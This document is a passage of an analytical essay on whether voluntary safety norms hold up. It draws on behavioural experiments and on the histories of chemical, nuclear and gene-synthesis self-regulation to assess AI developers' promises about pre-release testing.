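Andrighetto, Grieco and Tummolini (2015), in *Perceived legitimacy of normative expectations motivates compliance with social norms*, looked for people who would follow a norm even if breaking it brought no sanction, not even the loss of another person's good opinion. They recruited 318 students in Rome for a game between two strangers. The first player could take €5 for each of them or trust the second. A trusted player could keep €14 and leave the first with nothing, or take €10 and roll a die that gave the first player €12 five times in six and nothing otherwise. Rolling the die was the honest choice and cost the second player €4. The first player would learn afterwards which option she had chosen.

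In two of the three main treatments, the second player could also secretly keep €13, leave the first player with nothing and make him believe that he had lost the die roll. He never learned that she had this option. A player who only wanted to look honest would take it, so one who rolled the die presumably wanted to do what the other expected of her. In two treatments, the second player could first send a written message, and many promised to roll.

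| | Rolled the die | Took the secret way out | Kept the €14 openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message, no way out (39 pairs) | 54% | Not available | 46% |
| Message and way out (40 pairs) | 32.5% | 20% | 47.5% |
| Way out, no message (40 pairs) | 17.5% | 22.5% | 60% |

About a third of those who could send a message therefore complied, even though they could have cheated at almost no cost and without detection. Andrighetto and colleagues also asked them about their beliefs. In this treatment, players were more likely to roll if they believed that more first players felt entitled to a roll (a correlation of 0.29) or that more people in their own position thought they ought to roll (0.33). Their choices did not correlate significantly with how many people they thought would roll, or with how many they thought the first players expected to do so. Andrighetto and colleagues conclude that the players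 were motivated by expectations they regarded as legitimate.

This is the opposite of Bicchieri and Xiao's result, but it comes from 40 people, of whom 13 rolled. The first of the two correlations is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Players' own view of whether they ought to roll was about as closely related to their choices, so some of them may have been following their conscience rather than a norm. The pattern was reversed in the treatment without a secret way out, where only beliefs about what first players were counting on were significantly correlated with rolling.

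Correlations of this kind have often failed to replicate. Andrighetto and colleagues also repeated an earlier version of the game, which Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg published in 2006. In the original, players who thought that others were counting on them were more likely to roll. Andrighetto and colleagues found no significant relationship, and neither did two other research teams. The simpler finding that messages increased honest behaviour is safer to rely on, and it agrees with many other experiments. Promises were the only kind of message that clearly made a difference, although the players who promised may have been more honest to begin with.

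### How accurately people guess

Researchers cannot observe people's beliefs, and people asked about theirs may give answers that make themselves or their group look good. Bicchieri and other experimenters therefore pay participants for accurate guesses about others. Bicchieri and colleagues describe an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez in which one player proposed how to divide $10 and a second player could accept or refuse. If the second player refused, neither got anything. The proposer could propose an equal split, propose keeping $8, or let a coin decide between those two divisions.

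On average, responders guessed that 28 per cent of proposers would choose to keep $8, but only 12 per cent did. Proposers overestimated how often responders would punish a low offer. Just over half of them thought that most responders would refuse $2, but only a quarter of responders did. Firms have less reason to comply if they underestimate their rivals' honesty, but more if they overestimate their customers' readiness to walk away. Until a firm tested it, a threat that few people would carry out could sustain a norm for some time.

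Proposers also overestimated how many responders would call the coin toss fair. On average they guessed 79 per cent, but only 52 per cent did. The coin toss was better for the proposer than an equal split, and people can persuade themselves that others approve of whatever suits them. Kölle and Quercia asked observers instead of players partly for this reason.

Another common method, which Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber introduced in 2013, pays participants for giving the same answer as others. In *On the stability of norms and norm-following propensity*, for instance, adolescents in Northern Ireland and Bogotá rated each possible gift in a dictator game on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate. The payment encourages each person to report the shared view instead of a private one. But D'Adda and colleagues note that the method is unsuited to measuring how much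 people disagree, so they paid participants to guess the whole range of others' opinions instead.

*Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* objects more broadly that it is an overstatement to say such experiments measure social norms at all, though they do help researchers understand how beliefs about norms relate to choices in the laboratory. Outsiders lack even this evidence about developers. No one pays executives for accurate guesses about their rivals, and an executive who publicly predicts that competitors will test may be trying to persuade them to do so.

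### Getting stuck and getting out

People in assurance games often fail to reach the outcome they all prefer, and group size strongly affects whether they do. In 1990 John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil reported a weakest-link experiment in which each player chose a number from 1 to 7. A player's payment rose by 20 cents for each step up in the group's lowest number and fell by 10 cents for each step up in the player's own number. Each player earned $1.30 a round if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

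The researchers had 107 students play in seven groups of 14 to 16. In the first round, 31 per cent chose 7 and only 2 per cent chose 1. After each round the players learned the lowest number chosen in their group, and by the tenth round 72 per cent were choosing 1. But when the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs reached 7 and stayed there.

The belief threshold explains much of this difference. Choosing one step higher costs 10 cents and brings in 20 if everyone else chooses at least that high, so a player should do it if she thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that they will. With one partner, she needs to be 50 per cent confident in that person. With 15 others who choose independently, she needs to be about 95 per cent confident in each of them. A player in a pair can also choose a high number for a few rounds to show her partner that it is safe to follow,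 but in a group of 16 the others see only the lowest number.

Large groups can coordinate better if they start small. In experiments that Roberto Weber published in 2006, groups began as pairs, which coordinated easily, and slowly added newcomers who knew how the group had played so far. Some of these groups still chose high numbers after growing to 12 members, whereas groups that started at that size did not. An industry norm might likewise start better with two developers that have tested reliably for several releases than with a declaration that everyone signs on the same day, provided that later entrants can see the two developers' record.

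A temporary reward can also help. Jordi Brandts and David Cooper (2006) had groups of four students play the employees of a firm. Each student chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours, and each step of 10 hours cost 50 points. All four received a bonus for each step of the lowest effort in the group. The bonus was 60 points at first, and most groups fell to low effort. The researchers then raised it to 80, 100 or 140 points, and in some groups later reduced it.

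| Bonus for each step | Trust needed that all three others will take the step | Trust needed in each, if they choose independently |
|---|---|---|
| 60 points | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 80 points | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 100 points | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 140 points | 0.36 | 0.71 |

Higher bonuses raised effort, but large increases did no more than small ones. If only payoffs had mattered, a bonus of 140 should have raised effort much more than one of 80. A likely reason it did not is that any increase prompted all four players to try again, and each knew that the others had seen it too. Once a group had reached high effort, reducing the bonus had little effect, because the players had seen one another work hard. If large customers paid a premium for tested models for only a year or two, firms might therefore keep testing after the premium ended, provided they were in an assurance game.

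A committed minority can also change a group's established convention. Damon Centola and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups, where pairs earned money by giving the same name to a picture. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added participants who always used a different one. They varied the size of this minority from about 15 to 35 per cent of the group. Minorities below about 25 per cent failed to change the convention, while larger ones converted the rest of the group.

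As in the naming game with language models, the participants didn't care which name they used, so the figure cannot simply be applied to developers. In a 2021 experiment by James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler, participants faced a penalty for departing from what others did, while the benefit of changing grew gradually. A model based on these penalties and benefits correctly predicted in 96 per cent of cases whether a group would abandon a harmful norm. Even when members could set the penalty themselves, many groups kept the harmful norm because they set the penalty too high. Most groups did change when the researchers helped them reach a common understanding of the benefits. The share of members needed to change a group's norm therefore depends on the payoffs, and researchers would have to know developers' payoffs to estimate it for them.

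### Penalties from outside, by vote and from other players

In Kölle and Quercia's game, a player gains 10 tokens by giving nothing instead of everything, whatever the others do. A fine of 4 tokens would leave a profit of 6, so a selfish player would pay it. Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld (2006) studied fines of this kind in a public goods game. A mild fine did not bring about compliance when the experimenters imposed it, but players contributed much more when they had voted for it. A fine large enough to remove the profit from free riding worked without a vote.

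Tyran and Feld also measured beliefs. Players expected more cooperation from each other after a vote for the mild fine, and those who expected many others to comply tended to comply themselves. This fits McAdams's theory that a law can signal what others believe.

However, groups that vote for a rule may contain more cooperative people. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman controlled for this in a 2010 experiment. Pairs in a prisoner's dilemma belonged to larger groups that voted on whether to penalise a player who cheated a cooperating partner. The penalty turned the dilemma into an assurance game. A computer sometimes replaced the vote with a random decision, and everyone learned whether it had. Among people who had voted the same way and played under the same penalty, those whose group had chosen it by vote cooperated more than those who received it at random. The closest parallel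 for developers is a testing rule that the firms themselves have adopted, even if it carries only a small penalty.

The way a penalty is introduced can also make it less effective. In an experiment published in 2013, Roberto Galbiati, Karl Schlag and Joël van der Weele tested whether a sanction can signal that others have behaved badly. Pairs played a weakest-link game twice. In some sessions, the experimenters introduced a penalty for low effort before the second game. In others, a participant who had seen everyone's effort in the first game decided whether to introduce the same penalty. Players could infer that the penalty was a response to low effort only when a participant had introduced it.

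Cooperative players, who had the most to lose from pessimism, drew that conclusion, and for them the bad news cancelled the penalty's effect as an incentive. This supports the mechanism but limits the worry, since the penalty did not make matters worse for these players than having no penalty. The paired players also knew very little about each other, unlike firms that have watched one another's releases for years.

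Players can also punish each other. In a 2000 experiment, Fehr and Gächter let members of a public goods group pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing what each had contributed. Contributions rose towards the maximum in groups that stayed together, but declined when nobody could punish. In a 2008 study, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter repeated the game in 16 cities around the world and found that in some of them players also punished people who had contributed a lot. Punishment increased cooperation much less in those cities.

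Material sanctions may also be less common outside the laboratory. Andrighetto and colleagues cite Stanley Milgram's field experiment on people who pushed into queues, in which only 10 per cent of the reactions involved a material sanction and the rest were disapproving words or gestures. *A norm about harvest division*, a study of villagers who farm together, attributes their rule for sharing the harvest to a desire to follow tradition rather than to policing by neighbours. Unlike most laboratory players, the villagers were deciding for a whole household and would have to go on living together.

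### From students to companies

Almost every player in these experiments was spending the researchers' money. The students in Rome earned an average of €8.41, plus €2 for attending. Raihani and McAuliffe cite evidence that online dictators behave alike with $1, $5 or $10, but we can infer little from that range about a product release worth hundreds of millions. Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) varied the stakes in ultimatum games by a factor of 1,000 in villages in north-east India, and found that responders were much less willing to refuse a small share when the total was very large. A customer may likewise hesitate to boycott a careless developer if changing supplier would be very expensive.

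Companies also decide through committees, whose effect depends on the game. Francesco Feri, Bernd Irlenbusch and Matthias Sutter (2010) compared individuals with teams of three in six coordination games, with 1,101 participants, and found that teams reached the better outcomes more often. In prisoner's dilemmas, groups tend to do worse. Tim Wildschut and colleagues (2003) combined the results of many such experiments and found that groups competed more than individuals, partly because they trusted other groups less and partly because members could encourage each other's greed. So a board might be more likely than a single student to choose testing when the only firm to skip it earns 6, but less likely when that firm earns 10.

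Experienced managers seem to be better at coordinating groups, at least for a time. In 2006 David Cooper repeated the experiment on bonuses and effort with some participants acting as the firm's manager, who set the bonus and could send messages to the employees. Professionals from an executive business programme led their groups out of low effort faster than undergraduates did, though the undergraduates eventually caught up. These managers were leading employees within one firm, however. A developer's chief executive cannot set a bonus for rivals, and competition law also governs what she may say to them.

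Developers are few and have long relationships with each other, which gives them an advantage over most of the groups in the laboratory. A handful of firms that meet at every release are more like Van Huyck's fixed pairs than his groups of 16. In 2018 Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette surveyed experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas and found that players often failed to cooperate even when the future mattered enough to make joint cooperation self-enforcing. Cooperation became common only when it was also a good choice for players who seriously doubted each other. In the repeated six-week case, a discount factor of 0.3, with its belief threshold of 0.95, would therefore probably produce little testing, while a factor of 0.8, with a threshold of 0.14, could produce a good deal. However, players in these experiments usually know their payoffs and the chance of another round, and they see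 exactly what the other player did, whereas developers have to estimate all three.

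## What happened in chemicals, nuclear power and gene synthesis

Chemical makers, nuclear utilities and DNA manufacturers have all set themselves safety rules that cost far more than the few euros at stake in a laboratory experiment. They followed or broke those rules for years, in view of rivals they knew well. Their records are harder to interpret than experimental results because companies chose whether to join, and nobody asked their managers what they expected of one another.

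### The chemical industry's promise

On 3 December 1984 toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The disaster also hurt American chemical companies that had nothing to do with the plant. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of the industry rose from 40 to 58 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership.

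Members promised to follow ten principles and six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to adopt these practices but set no performance targets. For instance, a member had to keep reducing its waste but could decide how much and how. King and Lenox point out that a drive to use less office paper could have met this requirement. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive.

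Outsiders could not see when a company breached the codes, and the penalties for a breach were very light. The association held thousands of meetings a year, where a laggard might face some embarrassment in front of its peers. Its stated policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled anyone for this. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The penalties were light partly because competition law often restricts how companies can punish each other.

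King and Lenox could check the results only because a law already required factories to report their toxic emissions. They followed about 1,500 firms with 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. The programme included 130 of these firms by 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox added up each facility's emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's total with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

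Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began, and afterwards they improved no faster. In the simpler analysis they improved more slowly, by about a ninth of the typical variation between firms and years. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for each firm's fixed characteristics. That analysis depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it can't rule out a modest effect in either direction.

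The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, the average non-member's yearly improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while the average member's rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to the companies that had not joined. It is also possible that members reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirty, or that they had already made the easy improvements.

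A more serious problem is that the companies that joined may have differed from those that didn't in ways the data didn't capture. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed this by relying on the fact that a company joins with all its plants. In their example, political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow Chemical to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member for reasons unrelated to that plant's own pollution. If emissions in Louisiana changed afterwards, membership would be the likely cause. The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't make the Louisiana plant cheaper to clean up.

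In the final version of their study, published in 2013 and covering 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so membership cancelled about four years of progress. The increase is surprising because nothing in the codes encouraged pollution. King and Lenox had suggested that companies might try less hard after joining because they face less pressure from outsiders.

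The same two researchers got the opposite result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69 per cent. When they matched each member's plant with a similar non-member plant, the estimate fell to 0.66. Both methods indicate that membership reduced accidents, but the more than fourfold gap between the estimates is a reason to distrust the exact figures.

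So the programme may have worked for accidents but failed for pollution, possibly because an explosion makes the news and frightens the neighbours of every chemical plant, while an extra ton of emissions only appears in a government database. If so, members kept the part of their promise that would have hurt them all if broken. Neither study tested this explanation, and a company also has its own reasons to prevent explosions, which destroy its equipment and injure its staff.

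### How much one company's accident hurt the others

Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured how an accident at one chemical company affected the share prices of others over the following five days. They studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 in which someone was hurt or killed, excluding Bhopal itself. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1 per cent, and afterwards almost nothing.

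The companies that had the accidents lost only about 1 per cent on average over the whole period, so the middle figure means that for five years investors marked down the bystanders about as heavily as they usually marked down the company at fault. A manager deciding what to spend on safety had a financial reason to consider her own company's loss, but not the losses of all the others.

After 1989, accidents at member companies did less damage to the rest of the industry. Non-members benefited as much as members, so a company could gain from calmer investors without joining. Barnett and King think the programme worked mainly by informing people. Members opened their plants to visitors, explained the risks to local officials and coordinated their response when something went wrong. Investors may also have had other reasons to relax during the 1990s. Barnett and King looked for signs that memories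 of Bhopal had faded and found none, but accidents of any kind explain only 1 or 2 per cent of the share-price movements they studied.

Together with the pollution results, this finding casts doubt on the hope that a shared reputation will keep companies honest. The members were protecting their standing with the public, and better communication could do that without cleaner factories. It may even have weakened the original motive, because a company that is no longer hurt by a rival's accidents has less reason to find out whether that rival is careful.

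### Members that join for cover

A voluntary programme attracts both careful companies that want recognition and careless ones that want to appear careful. A member sued over an accident can also point out that it was following the industry's accepted practice. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports Lenox's view that the programme cost companies little and had no means of enforcement, so little kept careless companies out.

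Companies that join a voluntary scheme for cover do damage beyond their own pollution, because they make membership a worse guide to behaviour. Suppose that in a voluntary testing scheme, careful members test with probability 0.9 and members that joined for cover test with probability 0.1. A manager who can't tell them apart, and who thinks a quarter of the members joined for cover, trusts a randomly chosen member at 0.7. In the six-week case where the lone skipper earns 6, she tests because her trust is above the belief threshold of 0.6. If she comes to think that 40 per cent joined for cover, her trust falls to 0.58 and she stops testing, although she would have continued if she had known which members were careful. The remaining careful members then have reason to trust the scheme less, because she has stopped.

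King and Lenox found no exodus of the careful companies at that point, which could have undermined the programme's credibility. The companies that joined or left after 1990 were much like the existing members. But a disappointed member could more easily stay and quietly do less, because leaving the trade association would have meant giving up its lobbying and meetings.

King and Lenox concluded that enforcement probably needs "informed outsiders" who have no stake in the result and can see what a company does. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a later summary of this research from the Tuck School of Business, reports that successful programmes are backed by pressure from campaigners or the threat of a law, and often use third parties to check compliance. In 2005, Responsible Care began requiring every member to obtain certification from an outside auditor.

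*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on members' emissions compared with those of other plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how serious they were.

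These results do not show that inspection is useless, because the auditors checked a company's management system (its plans, records and responsibilities), which can be excellent even when a pipe is leaking. An audit that a polluting plant passes as easily as a clean one does not deter pollution, like the earlier testing body that condemned both kinds of firm equally often. The studies also can't rule out small improvements, particularly in accidents, which are rare at any one plant.

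### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within months the American utilities that ran nuclear plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) notes that President Carter's commission on the accident had called for an industry body to set and police its own standards, so the idea was not entirely the utilities' own. According to the National Academies, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also considering stricter rules at the time.

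The utilities had seen at Three Mile Island that one accident could harm them all. In *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, Wallace (2011), a former utility executive, counts 100 planned plants cancelled after the accident, although rising costs and weak demand for electricity were also leading utilities to cancel projects at the time. INPO's founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", and the political scientist Joseph Rees took the title of his 1994 study, *Hostages of Each Other*, from the remark. Rees describes the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success.

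Members promised to meet INPO's operating standards and to let it inspect their plants. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities spends a couple of weeks at each plant, watching people work and reading their records. Breaches are far easier to see than they were in the chemical industry, because a visiting shift supervisor can recognize a badly run control room. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 4.

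INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but its president goes through them each year with the chief executives, who can act on them, at a meeting closed to outsiders. The head of a badly run plant has to sit among people whose own plants could close if his has an accident, and who know the business too well to accept excuses. Secrecy prevents customers and neighbours from adding their own pressure, but it also gives a plant's staff less reason to hide problems from the inspectors.

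A poor rating can cost money as well. The utilities insure much of their property through a company they jointly own, which requires INPO membership and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the federal regulator, claims that it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO. The federal Price-Anderson Act also makes every reactor's owner contribute if the damages from an accident anywhere in the country exceed the responsible plant's insurance. In 1979 the contribution was at most $5 million per reactor, which was small compared with the cost of losing a plant.

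The regulator behind this peer pressure can shut a plant down, a threat that even a chief executive unmoved by his colleagues' disapproval could not ignore. King and Lenox recount that Rees called the regulator the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They add that INPO had twice shown its own assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how peer pressure and regulation worked together. INPO's inspectors had complained about the plant for years, with little result. In March 1987 the regulator closed it after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that its senior management was at fault, and in 1988 the company's two top executives left. Disapproval from peers had much more force once the plant was closed and the owner needed permission to restart it.

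More recently, Arkansas Nuclear One's INPO rating improved from 3 to 1 in two years, according to the electrical workers' union IBEW, which credits better relations between staff and management. The federal regulator had also placed the plant under extra scrutiny, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

The same problem affects the industry's whole record. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which reported that over 30 years the nuclear industry had greatly reduced its emergency shutdowns and cut radiation accident rates by a factor of six. The commission gave INPO part of the credit. Wolak and Taylor, comparing nuclear power with finance, likewise count INPO's thorough monitoring and strong incentives among the reasons the nuclear industry has managed risk relatively well.

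But every utility joined INPO at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this as a general obstacle to studying programmes in concentrated industries. The regulator also ordered many changes after Three Mile Island, and operators everywhere gained experience as their plants aged. Researchers at least tried to separate such influences from the programme's effect in chemicals, but they can't do so for nuclear power. The evidence that INPO worked comes mainly from people who watched it operate, not from comparisons with a control group like those suggesting that Responsible Care failed. If every chemical company had joined in 1990, emissions would still have fallen by a large amount, and the programme might now have an excellent reputation.

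### Did shared exposure make the nuclear rule self-enforcing?

Many people attribute INPO's success to utilities behaving carefully because one accident could ruin them all. This explanation relies on a very large Shared Downside, one of Askell and colleagues' five factors. A simple calculation shows how much of INPO's success it can explain.

Suppose there are 50 utilities, and a disaster at any plant closes the whole industry and costs each of them 1,000. A careful utility never has a disaster, while a careless one has a 2 per cent chance of causing one. If the other 49 are careful, being careful saves a utility 20 on average, which is 2 per cent of 1,000. If the other 49 are careless, there is a 63 per cent chance that one of them will close the industry anyway, so the utility's own care saves it only about 7.

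| Cost of being careful | Best choice if the other 49 are careful | Best choice if the other 49 are careless | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Careful | Careful | None of the earlier ones; expectations don't matter |
| 10 | Careful | Careless | Assurance game |
| 25 | Careless | Careless | Prisoner's dilemma |

Shared exposure therefore makes care self-enforcing only if care is fairly cheap. At a cost of 10, a utility doesn't need much confidence in the others, because care remains worthwhile until 35 of the other 49 are careless. At a cost of 25, the prospect of a common disaster is not enough to make a utility take care, although the utilities would be far better off if they all paid, because universal carelessness would cost each of them about 636 on average.

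The reason is that a utility weighs only its own share of the damage. In the example, a careless plant in an otherwise careful industry costs its owner 20 on average and costs the other 49 utilities a total of 980. Shared exposure therefore gives those 49 a strong reason to pay for inspectors and put pressure on the careless owner, but gives the owner a much weaker reason to spend money on safety.

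This matches what the utilities did. If their common interest had been enough, they would not have needed ratings or insurance conditions, and Peach Bottom's managers would not have needed a federal order to take INPO seriously. The NRC, the industry's regulator, writes in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* that the industry committed itself to INPO because it recognized that one utility's actions affect all the others. The claim that this recognition led the utilities to support an inspectorate is easier to defend than the claim that fear of a shared disaster made each of them careful.

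For a time, an accident at one chemical company could also badly hurt the others, as share prices after Bhopal show, but the industry built a much weaker system than nuclear utilities did. One difference was that a chemical company could spend less on safety and undercut its rivals. Utilities in the 1980s had less to gain from doing so. Most had their own service areas, so they could not take each other's customers, and state regulators set their prices and usually let them recover reasonable safety costs from customers.

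After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling, and its co-chairman Bill Reilly said such a body would have to supplement strong federal regulation. In the subtitle of the slides *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, Ellis (2015), a former head of INPO, asks why self-regulation works in that industry and why it can't be replicated.

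### DNA made to order

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA from a sequence that a customer sends them. Almost all their orders are for ordinary research, but a few could help someone produce a dangerous virus or toxin. A company can reduce that risk by comparing each sequence with a list of dangerous ones and by checking who the customer is. Screening costs money, mostly for the staff who look into doubtful orders, and it delays some legitimate customers, so a rival that skips it can be slightly cheaper and faster.

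This rule followed warnings from scientists and journalists, rather than a disaster. Since the early 2000s they had said that dangerous DNA might be available by post. In 2005 the magazine *New Scientist* asked companies how they dealt with this risk. Of the 12 that replied, five said they screened every order, four said they screened some and three said none.

In 2009, gene synthesis companies argued about how strict a common screening rule should be. Two of the larger companies proposed a cheap automated check, while a group of mostly German firms was drafting a code that required trained staff to review doubtful orders. The two companies dropped their proposal after it was criticized. That November, they and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol included human review. The weaker standard had come close to becoming the one that everyone expected.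 The episode suggests that companies care how their standard compares with a rival one, at least while outsiders are watching.

Members of the consortium promise to screen every gene customers order, verify customers' identities, keep records for years and report suspicious orders to the authorities. The consortium says its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. It has made that claim since its early days, although the market has grown and changed a great deal since then, and outsiders have no good way to check the figure.

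Even if the figure is right, the remaining 20 per cent matters more here than it would in most industries, because a customer whom one DNA company refuses may look for another that doesn't screen. In chemicals, the air is cleaner even if only four-fifths of output comes from clean plants. The screening rule resembles the weakest-link game, in which one player who doesn't comply spoils the result for everybody. Member companies nevertheless have private reasons to keep screening. A company that supplied a terrorist would face ruin whatever its rivals did, and export controls already forbid it to ship some sequences to some destinations without a licence.

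Rivals and customers cannot tell from a tube of DNA whether the seller screened the order, so a breach would come to light only if someone misused the product or tested the company. The consortium has no inspectors like INPO's, and its harshest penalty is expulsion.

In the best-known test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the knowledge of the FBI, ordered pieces of a dangerous virus from 38 companies in 2023, and 36 filled the order. The 38 included both members of the consortium and outsiders, and since only two refused, most of each group must have filled the order. Industry representatives disputed how well the test represented a real threat, and a single test can't show how companies handle other orders. But membership was a poor guide to the result in this one, and a careful company would have been wrong to trust the average member to refuse.

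The companies were not necessarily all free riders, because a company can keep its promise to screen but use a method that misses some dangerous orders. In the 2005 survey, some companies said openly that they didn't screen, whereas the later test found companies whose screening did not stop the order. Companies that don't screen need a reason to comply, while those whose screening fails need a better standard and regular tests against it.

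Governments have been slow to turn the promise into law. The United States issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and strengthened it in 2023. A framework of April 2024 required researchers with federal money to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025, just as that requirement was taking effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an enforced version that would not rely on companies' own declarations. Early in 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department write binding rules.

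Britain published guidance in October 2024 asking companies to screen, with no penalty for those that don't. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would impose screening duties on companies that sell synthetic DNA if the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. At the start of 2026, none of the three had a law in force that specifically required every seller to screen its orders.

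The American framework of 2024 put the pressure on buyers. A university that might lose its grants has a strong reason to ask its supplier about screening, and a supplier that wants universities as customers has a reason to screen. Companies could then expect their competitors to screen without trusting one another's good intentions. The uncertainty since May 2025 probably weakened that expectation, although nobody has published a measurement of what the companies believe about each other.

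### Comparing the three

| | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Gene synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of breaches | Low for the codes; emissions are public by law | High for inspectors, chief executives and insurers; ratings are secret from the public | Very low unless someone places a test order |
| Shared downside | Large after Bhopal, small once Responsible Care began | Very large; one accident could close or restrict every plant | Probably large after a disaster, but none has happened |
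| Number of firms | 130 to 160 members among about 1,500 firms | A few dozen utilities, all members | Five founders and many later members; an unknown number outside |
| Background law | Emissions reporting and pollution limits, but no duty to follow the codes | Licences, and a regulator that can shut a plant | Export controls and mostly voluntary guidance |
| Recorded result | More pollution or no change; probably fewer accidents | Large safety gains that nobody can attribute to INPO alone | 36 of 38 companies filled a test order |

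Three cases are too few to establish that all these conditions are necessary, even though nuclear power has the most favourable entry in nearly every row. The nuclear utilities were few, had inspectors, feared a common disaster and faced a powerful regulator, so their record doesn't show what would have happened if one of these had been missing. Testing that would require, for instance, an industry with good inspectors but no regulator, or one with a regulator and hundreds of firms. King and Lenox similarly note that their study, despite its thousands of observations, covers a single case, Responsible Care.

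These industries are also unusual in having adopted a voluntary rule. Nash finds that trade associations adopt environmental codes only where the public and the government regard the industry as dangerous or untrustworthy. Industries whose members distrusted each other too much to begin, or whose programmes collapsed within a year, leave few records. These three cases may therefore make voluntary rules look easier to start than they are.

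The largest gap is that the researchers didn't record how likely plant managers thought it was that their competitors were keeping the rule. They measured emissions, accidents, share prices and filled orders. Without a record of expectations, we can't tell whether a chemical company that did little distrusted its rivals or would have cheated no matter how well they behaved.

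## What AI developers promised about pre-release testing and what they did

AI developers have put some of their expectations about one another in writing. Since 2023 they have made public promises about testing, and several have published policies on how they might respond if a competitor is less careful. Nobody collected anything comparable from chemical companies or nuclear utilities. The AI developers wrote these documents expecting outsiders to read them, so their promises have to be checked against what they did.

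### Promises to three governments

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at President Biden's White House. They agreed to red-team their systems, which means having testers attack them to find out what harm they could do, and to share information about risks with other organisations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*. They also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety tests. Eight more companies joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple followed in 2024.

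The commitments set no minimum testing period and did not define an adequate test. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* notes that they were non-binding and covered only future models better than those already available. A company could therefore release a model slightly weaker than the best on the market without testing it and still comply.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made stronger promises. They included xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, neither of which had signed in 2023. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* reports that the companies agreed to publish how they would measure the risks of their most capable models and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. This gave them a reason to test, since a company can't know whether it has to hold a model back until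 it has tested it. But each company decided for itself how much risk was too much, so two rivals could both keep the promise with very different tests. By the end of 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published safety policies of this kind.

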